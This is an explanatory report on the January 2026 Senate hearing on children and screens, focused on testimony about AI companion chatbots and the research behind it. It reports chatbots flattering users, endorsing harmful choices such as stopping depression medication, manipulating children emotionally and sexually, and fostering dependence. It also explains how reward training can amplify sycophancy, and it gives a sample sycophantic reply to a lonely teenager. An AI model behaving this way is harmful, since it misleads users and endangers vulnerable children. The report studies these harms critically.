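# The January 2026 Senate "Plugged Out" Hearing and AI Companion Chatbots for Children

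## What was the hearing, and why was it called?

On 15 January 2026 the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing titled "Plugged Out: Examining the Impact of Technology on America's Youth". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the committee. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Four witnesses testified: the psychologist Jean Twenge, the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, the former teacher Emily Cherkin and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky. Cruz called the hearing to discuss how much time children spend on screens, and whether schools add to it by issuing laptops and tablets. AI companion chatbots were a side topic, but when Cantwell asked whether Congress should act on AI, Twenge said that companion apps worried her even more than social media, and Radesky said that they exploit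 children's need for attachment.

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Companies design or market AI companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, for friendship, romance or emotional support, often giving them a name and a personality. They build general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, for many tasks, from homework to computer code, though some people use these as companions too. In testimony to a House subcommittee, which appears in Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei treated therapy chatbots, designed specifically for mental health, as a third kind. Wei cited a safety test in which AI companions responded appropriately to teenagers' mental health emergencies 22% of the time, compared with 83% for general-purpose chatbots.

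These labels describe what a company sells, which may differ from how people use it. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night is using a general-purpose product as a companion, and a rule that covers only companion products could fail to cover that use.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user, even when that means being inaccurate or acting against the user's interests. According to Wei, chatbots endorse users' ill-advised behaviour 50% more than humans would. Radesky (2026), in *Written Testimony*, described researchers who posed as teenagers on Character.AI. A chatbot agreed with one supposed teenager that she should stop taking her depression medication.

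### Two earlier hearings on chatbots

Congress had already held two hearings specifically about chatbots. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held the first on 16 September 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described it as lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Three parents testified under oath. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine had each lost a son to suicide, and a mother who appeared as Jane Doe said her son had harmed himself after months on Character.AI. All three families had sued. Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also spoke. Hawley said Meta and other companies had declined to send anyone.

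On 18 November 2025 a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard three experts, also under oath: Wei, the psychiatrist John Torous of Harvard Medical School and the privacy researcher Jennifer King of Stanford. The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, asked for a balanced discussion of benefits and harms, and Wei gave evidence of both. One therapy chatbot had reduced depression by about half over eight weeks, Wei said, though the researchers compared its users only with people on a waiting list.

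### The panel and its powers

Cruz picked three of the four witnesses for the January hearing, including Cherkin, according to Klein and Langreo's *Should Schools Curtail the Use of Technology?* (2026). The panel included no bereaved parent and nobody from an AI company. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, objected to the companies' absence. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Committee United in Support of Limiting Kids' Screen Time* (2026) reported that Luján wanted Congress to subpoena the heads of the largest social media companies, and that Cruz replied that Luján was "preaching to the choir". Klein and Langreo also reported that AI companies had argued that AI needs regulation at a House hearing on 13 January, two days before the Senate hearing.

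Twenge, a professor of psychology at San Diego State University, studies how the mental health of young Americans has changed over time. In the testimony *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops*, Twenge (2026) dated the decline in teenagers' mental health and test scores to around 2012 and attributed much of it to phones and social media. Twenge recommends a minimum age of 16 for social media. The testimony also mentions Twenge's book *10 Rules for Raising Kids in a High-Tech World*, which promotes delaying children's first smartphone.

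Horvath directs LME Global, an education consulting company. In *Written Testimony*, Horvath (2026) argued against most classroom technology and cited Horvath's own book, *The Digital Delusion*, published by LME Global Press. Cherkin teaches at the University of Washington and founded the Screentime Consultant, a business that advises parents on the harms of children's device use. In *Testimony of Emily B. Cherkin*, Cherkin (2026) told the senators that she takes no money from technology companies.

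Radesky directs developmental behavioural paediatrics at the University of Michigan Medical School and runs a federally funded laboratory that studies how young children and parents use mobile devices. She wrote two policy statements on children and media for the American Academy of Pediatrics. In 2024 and 2025 she led the first behavioural team at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Her testimony represented only her own views. She supports the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would give online platforms used by minors a duty of care, or legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

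Three of the four write or consult for a living on the dangers of screens and had taken public positions well before the hearing, though that does not make them wrong. More important for the subject of chatbots, only Radesky had prepared evidence on companions. Twenge and Horvath did not discuss them in their written testimony, and Cherkin referred to AI only once, citing the 26% of 13- to 17-year-olds who use ChatGPT for schoolwork. These three otherwise discussed AI only in answer to a question from Cantwell.

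Senators question witnesses at a hearing, and the statements go into a printed record. The record of this hearing is S. Hrg. 119-472, the U.S. Senate's *Plugged Out* (2026). A hearing can draw attention to a problem and build support for a bill, but it cannot change the law, order a company to alter a product or decide whether a chatbot caused a death. Witnesses do not face cross-examination or rules of evidence as they would at a trial.

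Committees vote on bills in sessions separate from hearings. Cruz sponsors the Kids Off Social Media Act (KOSMA) with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. The Senate Commerce Committee had already approved the bill by voice vote on 5 February 2025, according to its official report, *Kids Off Social Media Act* (2025). Eleven months later, the bill still needed votes in the full Senate and the House, and the president's signature.

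### Screen time and school laptops

The Senate Commerce Committee announced that the hearing would examine how "early, excessive use" of smartphones, tablets and laptops can harm children's development and wellbeing. It would also cover how hard it is for parents to limit screen time when schools hand out personal devices.

Cruz opened by saying that children aged 8 to 12 now use screens for an average of five and a half hours a day, and teenagers for 8 hours and 39 minutes, according to the text of his remarks in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. The committee's report on KOSMA gives almost identical figures (5 hours 33 minutes for the younger group) and cites a 2021 Common Sense Media survey, so the figures Cruz presented as current were more than four years old. The survey was conducted during the pandemic, when media use had risen 17% since 2019, and before ChatGPT was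 released in November 2022, so it doesn't cover how children use today's chatbots.

Cruz then turned to schools, where he said most students now have an assigned laptop or tablet, often without parental controls. He accepted that technology has a role in the classroom but asked whether giving each child a device improves results. Horvath and Cherkin wanted to end the practice, at least for younger pupils.

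Horvath's written evidence is weaker than his claim at the hearing that all such devices "are going to hurt learning". He cited a correlation in international tests, where students who report more classroom computer use score lower. He also tabulated average effects from many earlier studies of educational technology, giving −0.09 standard deviations in literacy and mathematics and −0.18 in science. According to a note to the table, he first subtracted 0.42, his benchmark for the effect of ordinary teaching. The original effects were positive, at about 0.33 and 0.24, so on these numbers students who used the technology still gained, but by less than his benchmark.

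Before the hearing, the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN, 2026) and 16 other education and library groups, including the two largest teachers' unions, had tried to answer this case in a letter to Cruz and Cantwell dated 13 January. They argued that "screen time" is not a single category, and that supervised use of a reading program in class differs fundamentally from unsupervised entertainment at home. They noted that the Children's Internet Protection Act already requires schools that receive federal internet discounts to block obscene and harmful content, and they wanted local educators and families to decide the rest. In the federal survey they cited, 93% of public schools agreed that technology helped students learn more actively, but the survey recorded schools' opinions of their own practice and did not measure learning. Many of the signatories also represent institutions that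 receive the discounts. The letter's references to AI concern classroom tools and job skills.

Cruz mentioned AI once in his published remarks, when he condemned deepfake pornography and praised the Take It Down Act, the law he wrote with Senator Amy Klobuchar against it. He did not mention chatbots. In *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement*, Cantwell (2026) criticised the chatbot Grok for producing sexualised images, including of minors, cited Radesky's evidence that children think AI products can have feelings and be their friends, and urged Congress not to stop states from legislating.

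### The dispute over E-Rate

The parties disagreed most sharply about internet subsidies. Congress authorised the E-Rate programme in 1996 to give schools and libraries discounts on internet connections. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs it, and the Commerce Committee oversees the FCC. In July 2024, under President Biden, the FCC let schools and libraries spend E-Rate money on Wi-Fi hotspots, small devices that they could lend to people without internet at home.

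Supporters wanted poorer students to be able to do their homework. Cruz objected that the government was paying for unsupervised internet access, and the Senate passed his resolution to overturn the expansion, as THE Journal's *Senate Votes to Rescind E-Rate Program Funding Loaner WiFi Hotspots for Schools* (2025) reported. The House had not acted on the resolution by January 2026, but the FCC, under a new chairman, had already reversed the expansion itself. On 30 September, an FCC order (2025) ended support for off-campus hotspots, and an FCC ruling (2025) ended it for Wi-Fi on school buses. One of the three commissioners dissented from both.

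K-12 Dive reported that Cruz praised this reversal in his opening remarks. The committee's "as delivered" text of the remarks does not include that praise, only his hope that the House would pass his resolution.

Cantwell answered that Congress should pass privacy protections for children, such as KOSA and an update to COPPA, the existing children's privacy law, instead of "threatening E-Rate connectivity for schools". Edward Markey of Massachusetts defended the hotspots as a way to give low-income students the same chances as wealthier classmates. Radesky also had complaints about school devices, but she sided with the Democrats on E-Rate. In her written testimony, she warned that rural and urban schools rely on it for administration as well as teaching. When Luján asked what would happen if the money stopped, she said career and technical training would suffer, according to ACTE's *Senate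 Holds Hearing on the Impact of Screen Time on America's Youth* (2026).

The threat to E-Rate grew after the hearing. On 25 June 2026 the FCC opened a new rulemaking on the programme as part of what it called a "top-to-bottom" evaluation (FCC, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's E-Rate Proposal Draws Early Pushback from Schools, Libraries* reported that the agency was asking about screen-time limits, parental opt-outs and ending the subsidy, worth roughly $2.5 billion a year. The question was still open in September, when Meltzer's (2026) *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* described E-Rate as the fifth-largest source of federal money for schools.

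### The Kids Off Social Media Act

Cruz most wanted to advance the U.S. Senate's *Kids Off Social Media Act* (KOSMA, 2025). The bill would bar social media platforms from letting children they know are under 13 open or keep an account. It would also bar platforms from using personal data to choose which posts to show users under 17, apart from a few basic facts such as age, language and town. Teenagers could still search and see posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce these rules, and states could pass stricter ones.

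Under the second part of the bill, schools would have to block social media on the services, devices and networks that the E-Rate programme supports in order to keep their E-Rate discounts. KOSMA does not ban phones, although Cruz told the hearing that it "gets cell phones out" of the classroom. The blocking rule would not seem to cover a pupil's own phone using mobile data.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill on the day of the hearing. Its vice president Amy Bos argued in *Senate Commerce Should Empower and Educate Parents on Digital Safety & Leadership* that KOSMA would in effect force all Americans to hand over sensitive documents to use the internet, creating "honeypots" of data for hackers. She wanted Congress to teach parents about the controls that companies already offer. The bill states that it does not require age verification, but it counts a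 platform as knowing a user's age when the circumstances would make it clear to a reasonable person. According to the committee's report, platforms could no longer rely only on the age a user types in. The objection has some force because a cautious company might start checking documents to protect itself, but "all Americans" overstates what the bill requires. Cherkin thought the bill too mild, calling it a start and saying she would raise the minimum age to 18.

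KOSMA would do little about companion chatbots. It defines a social media platform as a service that works primarily as a community forum for material users post and earns its money mainly from advertising or selling personal data. Companion chatbot users mostly exchange messages with software, and the company may earn its money from subscriptions. A chatbot inside a social media app is a partial exception, because a child under 13 would lose access to it along with the account, although a 14-year-old would keep both.

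## What was said about AI companions, and who said it?

Cantwell brought companion chatbots into the hearing; neither Cruz's opening remarks nor KOSMA dealt with them. In an opening statement mostly about social media, she said that X's chatbot Grok had been producing nearly 10,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour in the previous week, and called on the FTC to enforce the Take It Down Act. She had also joined Klobuchar in writing to the Consumer Product Safety Commission about toys with built-in AI.

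Cantwell cited children's belief that AI friends have feelings as a reason for the letter. In Radesky's written testimony, the evidence that children believe this comes from a 2021 study of what 6- to 10-year-olds thought about a voice assistant. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*, said children hold the same beliefs about chatbots inside toys, although the study tested neither chatbots nor toys.

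### Four answers to one question

Austin County News Online lists the start of the senators' questions at about 35 minutes into the video and AI and chatbots at 41 minutes, which is probably when Cantwell's turn began. She asked all four witnesses whether Congress should act on AI, suggesting in the same question that AI would "quadruple" the problems they had just described. All four said yes.

Twenge answered first and conceded that there was less research on AI because it was so new. She said that, as a parent and a researcher, she was more concerned about companion apps than about social media, but she cited no study for the comparison. She found it "terrifying" that children were having their first relationships with chatbots, and asked how that would carry over to relationships with people.

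Horvath said "I totally agree" and then talked about schoolwork. He said data from the past three years showed that ChatGPT was bad for learning in schools and that "cognition goes down whenever we touch it". He said it might be a good tool for adults, but not for children. His written testimony does not mention ChatGPT or any other chatbot, so it does not support these claims, including the word "whenever". The nearest thing in his table of results is "intelligent tutoring systems", programs that adapt exercises to each pupil. They had the best result of any technology he listed, scoring +0.10 after he subtracted his benchmark of 0.42. Those programs are not ChatGPT, so their result is only weak evidence of how ChatGPT affects pupils.

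Cherkin started to say that AI did not belong in children's hands "without" some condition, then corrected herself and said it did not belong in their hands at all. She argued this because she said AI made every existing problem with classroom technology worse, and she did not mention companions.

Radesky said that regulations were needed and that her biggest concern was attachment. She said children are "wired" to attach to other humans, and that in doing so they learn who they are and what a healthy relationship feels like. She added, "And the AI companions are exploiting this." She was more cautious in her written testimony, where she wrote that chatbots have "the potential to breed dependence" and described the harm in publicly known cases as "alleged".

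These answers total about 200 words, or roughly a minute and a half of speech. Only Twenge and Radesky talked about companions. The witnesses all said yes, but they had different worries. Horvath was worried about test scores, and a law that kept ChatGPT out of classrooms would satisfy him without affecting Character.AI.

Cantwell ended her turn by telling the witnesses, "you're basically saying AI is way worse" than social media. The press release went further, stating that "several" witnesses said companions were a greater threat to children's emotional development. In the transcript, only Twenge makes that comparison. A generous reader could count Horvath's "I totally agree" as a second instance, although he went on to say that learning was all he cared about. Radesky named attachment as her biggest concern about AI but did not rank companions against social media.

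### Feeds, chatbots and the Michigan bill

After the four answers, Cantwell began to conflate recommendation algorithms, which pick the posts or videos a user sees, with chatbots, which write replies to the user. She quoted a passage in which Cherkin had complained of "rage-bait content" in children's feeds, and then said "that is what these agents are doing". She said children were "being attacked by agents, by chatbots".

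A little later Cantwell asked about chatbots on TikTok that were attacking children over eating disorders. Radesky replied that she was not familiar with the case. The idea may have come from Cantwell's opening statement, which cited an Australian team's finding that TikTok's algorithm delivers one dieting or exercise video after another to people with eating disorders, and a Rutgers review of 20 studies linking social media to concerns about body image. Neither finding, as she described them, involved a chatbot, and she gave the committee no evidence that TikTok's chatbots attack children.

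Radesky brought the answer back to chatbots that do exist inside social media apps. Some companies build them into their products, she said, which is one way children discover them. She said families should be able to turn them off for free and opt out of algorithmic feeds. She advised parents to use news reports to raise the subject, by asking children whether they had seen anything similar and what they thought technology companies should do better.

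Cantwell also asked what Michigan, Radesky's home state, was doing. Radesky said that legislators there had just introduced a bill on companion chatbots. As she described it, the bill would:

- restrict companions that could encourage self-harm, suicide, violence, drug or alcohol use, or eating disorders
- stop chatbots from providing mental health therapy or suggesting illegal activities
- stop them from producing child sexual abuse material or having erotic exchanges with minors
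- limit engagement optimisation, the practice of designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it

She called sexual interaction "a big engagement way" for chatbots to gain users, but in that answer she offered no evidence for this accusation about motive. She added that states should remain free to pass AI bills.

Cantwell had a reason to want that last remark on the record because she had led the opposition to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws the previous summer. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

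### What Radesky and Twenge added

Cantwell's transcript covers only her own two turns. Fox News reported other remarks by Radesky and Twenge that are not in the transcript, so the witnesses must have also discussed AI at other points in the hearing.

Radesky told the senators that children go to AI when they are lonely, don't know whom to talk to, or worry about being judged. Her written testimony was less firm. In it, she expected that lonely teenagers would "likely" be drawn to chatbots, and she relied on research with adults. She also said that chatbots could give bad or unsafe advice, lead children "down a rabbit hole" of beliefs through sycophancy, and engage them sexually. According to Fox News, she wanted laws that would hold companies accountable for adverse events and set strict safety benchmarks. Her written testimony did not include these proposals. Its recommendations mostly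 concern educational technology, and the only AI safeguard among them is that school filters should be able to catch "unapproved AI products".

Twenge proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media and either 16 or 18 for companion apps. She warned about "AI boyfriends and girlfriends" and sexually explicit chat apps. She also asked for strict guardrails against harmful conversations with ChatGPT and similar tools, noting that some had already been linked to suicides. Fox News mentions no minimum age for those tools.

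The witnesses therefore disagreed more about the remedy than their four yeses suggest. If Congress chose the lower of Twenge's two ages, a 16-year-old could use a companion app. Cherkin would keep that teenager away from AI altogether. Radesky's proposals were mostly about how companies design and test their products, with a way for families to opt out. An unsigned video summary, *Lawmakers Hold Hearing on the Impact of Screen Time on Kids*, left out these differences and reported that witnesses urged Congress to ban AI chatbots and companion apps for minors, which fits only Cherkin's position and arguably Horvath's.

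### Other senators on AI

Few other senators are named in the record as raising AI. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked why YouTube showed so many advertisements to young children. In the exchange, which his office published as *Senator Schmitt Questions Witnesses About the Dangers Posed by Excessive Screentime* (2026), Radesky said she had seen YouTubers teaching others to make AI-generated nursery rhymes because children's videos sell so many advertisements. Schmitt had not asked about AI, and his remaining questions were about social media algorithms. Medill on the Hill, a student news service, reported that Cantwell also promoted her own bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, as a better way to regulate the technology.

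Whiteboard Advisors, writing for education leaders and technology suppliers, reported that senators from both parties raised alarm about chatbots and "companion" tools, but it didn't name the senators. Only one available quotation about companions from this hearing is attributed to a Republican senator, and that attribution is doubtful.

### Who said the line about 12-year-olds?

Five days after the hearing, *US lawmakers warn AI chatbots pose new risks to children*, a story by the Indian news agency IANS, quoted Cruz as saying "We don't want 12-year-olds having their first relationship with a chatbot" and calling the trend "deeply disturbing". Fox News attributed almost the same sentence to Twenge, but with "first romantic relationship". Several other quotations in the IANS story also differ from the official texts.

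| Speaker | Wording in IANS | Closest wording elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | "first relationship with a chatbot" | Fox News, quoting Twenge: "first romantic relationship with a chatbot" |
| Twenge | "These are sycophantic systems" | Cantwell's transcript: "psychophantic chatbots" |
| Cantwell | "amplifying every existing harm" | Her opening statement: AI "amplifies" existing "concerns" |
| Cantwell | "privacy and mental health concerns even more urgent" | Her opening statement: "privacy and social media concerns even more imperative" |
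| Radesky | "optimise time spent, attachment and dependency" | Broadband Breakfast: "optimize engagement" |
| Radesky | "sentinel events" | Her written testimony: "sentinel cases", with "sentinel events" in a footnote |

The evidence better supports attributing the line about 12-year-olds to Twenge than to Cruz. She had told Cantwell, in nearly the same words, that it was terrifying for children to have their first relationships with chatbots. The line also gives a reason for the minimum age she proposed, and Fox News reported the two together. Cruz did not mention chatbots in the remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published "as delivered", and Fox News quoted him only on screen time.

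Fox News also quoted Cantwell's closing words and Radesky's call for an opt-out, and both quotations match the transcript apart from a few small words. The Cantwell quotations in IANS are paraphrases, and one changes her meaning by replacing "social media" with "mental health".

Cruz could still have repeated Twenge's line or said something like it while questioning her, since his published remarks include only his opening statement. In April 2026 he and three other senators introduced a bill on minors' use of chatbots, which fits the sentiment but is poor evidence of what he said in January. Readers can check the exact words in the U.S. Senate's printed record, S. Hrg. 119-472, and the committee's video. Anyone quoting the line without checking these sources should credit it to Twenge, as reported by Fox News.

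Twenge evidently said "sycophantic", and whoever transcribed the exchange misheard it as "psychophantic". The press release repeats the misspelling, presumably because its writer copied the transcript, so it isn't independent evidence of what she said. IANS printed the right adjective but followed it with "systems" instead of "chatbots". It also reported Twenge as explaining that such systems "reinforce whatever the child is feeling", which is not in her answer to Cantwell. She may have said it in another exchange, since she spoke about AI more than once. LatestLY reprinted the IANS story with the disputed words in its headline, *These Are Sycophantic Systems*.

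In Radesky's case, the problem is more with what IANS added to her words. IANS reported that she wanted chatbot incidents treated as sentinel events "requiring immediate regulatory intervention". "Sentinel event" is a term from hospital safety. In her footnote, Radesky explained that a new pattern of infections after doctors start using a new medical device would set off a rapid review, followed by decisions on how to prevent more cases. She wrote only of the review and the decisions that follow it, not of immediate intervention. She did call for regulation at the hearing, so IANS may have joined two separate remarks.

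IANS also reported that she cited cases in which AI had encouraged self-harm, eating disorders or risky behaviour. The cases in her written testimony come from three news reports about lawsuits, two over teenagers' suicides and one over a chatbot that allegedly hinted a child should kill his parents. Her description of the Michigan bill mentions eating disorders as something a chatbot might encourage. IANS may have mistaken dangers that legislators wanted to prevent for things that had happened.

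The agency's paraphrases are more reliable than its quotations, so its story is reasonable evidence of which subjects came up but a poor source for anybody's exact words. It reported that children may turn to chatbots when lonely, anxious or afraid of judgement, and Fox News reported Radesky saying much the same.

### How much of the hearing concerned AI?

AI was a small part of the hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Screen Time Hearing* did not mention AI, and Radesky's long written testimony on apps, YouTube, phones and school devices included only three paragraphs on chatbots. AI took up about the last third of Cantwell's opening statement and most of her questions, which probably lasted about six minutes. It also came up in at least one other exchange, where Twenge proposed her age limits and Radesky listed the further risks. At least ten senators spoke,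 and most of what the press quoted from the others concerned social media, phones or internet subsidies.

Education and telecoms outlets reported the hearing in roughly those proportions. K-12 Dive led with social media and school devices and gave AI one sentence, about how it could worsen existing fears. Broadband Breakfast opened with the "bipartisan shellacking" of educational technology and mentioned AI products mainly when reporting Radesky's point about engagement. ACTE, which represents career and technical educators, focused its summary on screen time and social media on school laptops. Whiteboard Advisors listed AI safeguards as one of five policy efforts and quoted three heads of educational technology companies, whose products the witnesses had criticised. These outlets' readers had money and contracts at stake in the argument over school devices, which helps explain the emphasis.

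General news outlets differed in how much attention they gave AI companions. NTD's *Lawmakers Grapple With How to Re-Engage America’s Tech-Reliant Youth* (2026) opened with Cherkin's stories of children damaged by screens and mentioned AI companions when reporting Radesky's advice to parents. Fox News said that the hearing on screen time "took a darker turn" when experts warned about AI bots, and focused its story on those warnings. IANS never mentioned screen time as the subject, so someone who read only its story would think the committee had met to discuss chatbots.

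Cantwell's press release had already offered reporters that angle on the day of the hearing, with a headline calling AI a greater risk to children than social media. Fox News clearly had other sources too, because it quoted remarks by Twenge and Radesky that the release left out. The IANS story is closer to the release, since its first sentence compares chatbots with social media in the same way, but that alone does not show that the agency used the release.

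Later accounts of the hearing returned to the subject of schools. Fortune cited Horvath's claim that Generation Z is the first in modern history to be less cognitively capable than its parents. In *Why are math and reading test scores down*, Twenge said she had testified about how technology affects student performance.

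## Are companion chatbots designed to make children emotionally dependent?

Radesky told the senators that AI companions exploit children's need for attachment. Her accusation against their makers could mean that the products' features make children dependent, that companies knew this, or that they intended it. Researchers have good evidence that some common features keep people talking and make them want to return. There is less evidence about what companies knew, and very little that any of them set out to make children dependent.

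Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that going without it causes distress or the chatbot displaces human relationships. A child can use an app every day without becoming dependent. Most of the research on design measured how long people kept chatting or whether they wanted to come back, which is easier to test than dependence.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

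A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that a company first trains to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quoted OpenAI's description of what comes next: the company trains this base model further on "ideal responses written by humans". People then compare the model's replies, and this is the stage at which flattery tends to grow. Engineers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

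1. People read a prompt and two possible replies, and choose the reply they prefer.
2. The company uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score that predicts how much people will like it.
3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier research in which raters preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. The reward model learns this preference, and the third step can strengthen it.

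In the standard mathematical model, one reply's score minus another's is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is how hard the company pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

Suppose a user says something false, the base model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 60 to 40. If the training strength β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 39% of the time. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, and the chatbot agrees 76% of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes its usual behaviour. If raters had instead preferred correction by 60 to 40, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to about 5%.

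Human ratings can therefore push a chatbot either way. To find out how often they favour flattery, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that accepted the error scored higher on average.

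They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, the chatbot accepted more errors on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fewer on the rest. The questions had known answers, so the proportion could be quite different for a teenager's account of a quarrel with a friend.

Developers can also try to counter sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest change to the chatbot that would stop training from making it more sycophantic. They did not test the penalty in a full training run, and it depends on software that can reliably recognise agreement, but an earlier team had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

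### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quoted OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

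Shapira and colleagues suggest why such buttons might be risky. A rater who shares the user's mistake will probably prefer the reply that repeats it, and this should happen most when the same person asks the question and rates the answer. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up does both. They have not tested this conjecture, and the GPT-4o episode is consistent with it but does not prove it, because the new signal was only one part of the update.

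### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a chatbot approves of what the user has done. It tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts. It reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

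On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". This seems to mean 48 percentage points, or approval in about 87% of cases, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The researchers chose Reddit posts where the forum had found the writer at fault, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. The researchers say the result also held with other human judges. On the harmful statements, the models approved 47% of the time.

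These rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the advice questions, the median model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 cases. The results show that chatbots are lenient when they give a clear verdict, but not that they approve of almost everything a user tells them.

Wei told the House that chatbots endorse ill-advised behaviour 50% more than humans do. That figure matches the one in the preprint of this research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), but the preprint's figure covers users' actions in general, and many of the advice questions involved nothing ill-advised.

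The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version to endorse the user's actions and another to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

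In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed their judgement of who was right. If teenagers respond as these adults did, a label reminding them that they are talking to software might not protect them from flattery.

However, the participants' average age was 38, and none of them were children. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of disapproval. Although the title includes the claim that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", the experiments measured trust and a stated wish to return after one session. People can also wish to return to a helpful doctor, so that wish doesn't by itself show dependence.

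Suppose a 14-year-old writes, "Nobody at school likes me. You're the only one who gets me." A sycophantic chatbot might reply, "They don't deserve you. You don't need them when you have me." A better, more supportive reply might be, "That sounds really lonely, and I'm glad you told me. I'm a computer program, so I can't sit with you at lunch. Is there anyone you used to get on with, or an adult you trust?"

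Both replies are kind. The sycophantic one treats the child's painful guess about the whole school as a fact and offers the chatbot as the solution. The supportive one takes the feeling seriously without agreeing that nobody likes the child, and it points towards other people. If the company asked for a rating that night, the sycophantic reply might well score higher, but the rating would not measure whether the child had anyone to eat lunch with a month later.

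### What a companion product adds

Sycophancy can appear in any chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues tested general-purpose models. Companion products add features that make the conversation feel like a relationship, most obviously a persona. On Character.AI, any user can create a character, give it a personality and publish it for others, and some characters have voices that closely imitate celebrities. An app may also remember earlier conversations, so the character seems to know the user.

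In written testimony to the September 2025 Senate hearing, Torney (2025) said that companions say "I", describe feelings, keep validating the user's emotions and ask follow-up questions that extend the conversation. Many also claim to be real. Torney argued that developers engineer companions to maximise engagement, but the footnote to that claim cites a newspaper article and an investment firm's chart of app engagement. Such a chart can show that people use companion apps heavily, but not what the designers intended.

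Most of these companies earn more when people use their apps more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that, of six popular apps, three carried advertising and five sold premium extras. A subscription also gives a company a reason to keep users attached, because people who lose interest cancel.

Torney said that safety instructions become less effective as a chat grows, because newer text pushes them out of the model's working memory. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) reported something similar from its own tests, in which two chatbot characters eventually supported a user in stopping antidepressants and wrote personalised plans for it. A feature that keeps a teenager talking for longer could therefore make the chatbot less safe as well as harder to leave.

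Radesky argued in her written testimony that teenagers would be especially sensitive to sycophancy, mirroring and human-like empathy, because no other age group is as sensitive to belonging and rejection by peers. She added that teenagers get useful feedback from awkward moments with other people, but not from an endlessly agreeable companion. Her argument is a reasonable inference from what psychologists know about adolescence, but she cited no experiment that tested these features on teenagers.

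### The test on Character.AI

Radesky's main evidence about companion design came from ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which describes a test of Character.AI. ParentsTogether Action, a campaign group, ran the test with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for online child safety. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened accounts for them. They chose ten characters for each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes.

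After a 15-minute trial they dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies, which left 26 of the original 50 for longer conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours of chat they counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

- 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation
- 173 involved emotional manipulation and addiction
- 98 involved violence or harm to the user or others
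- 58 involved risks to mental health
- 44 involved racism or hate speech

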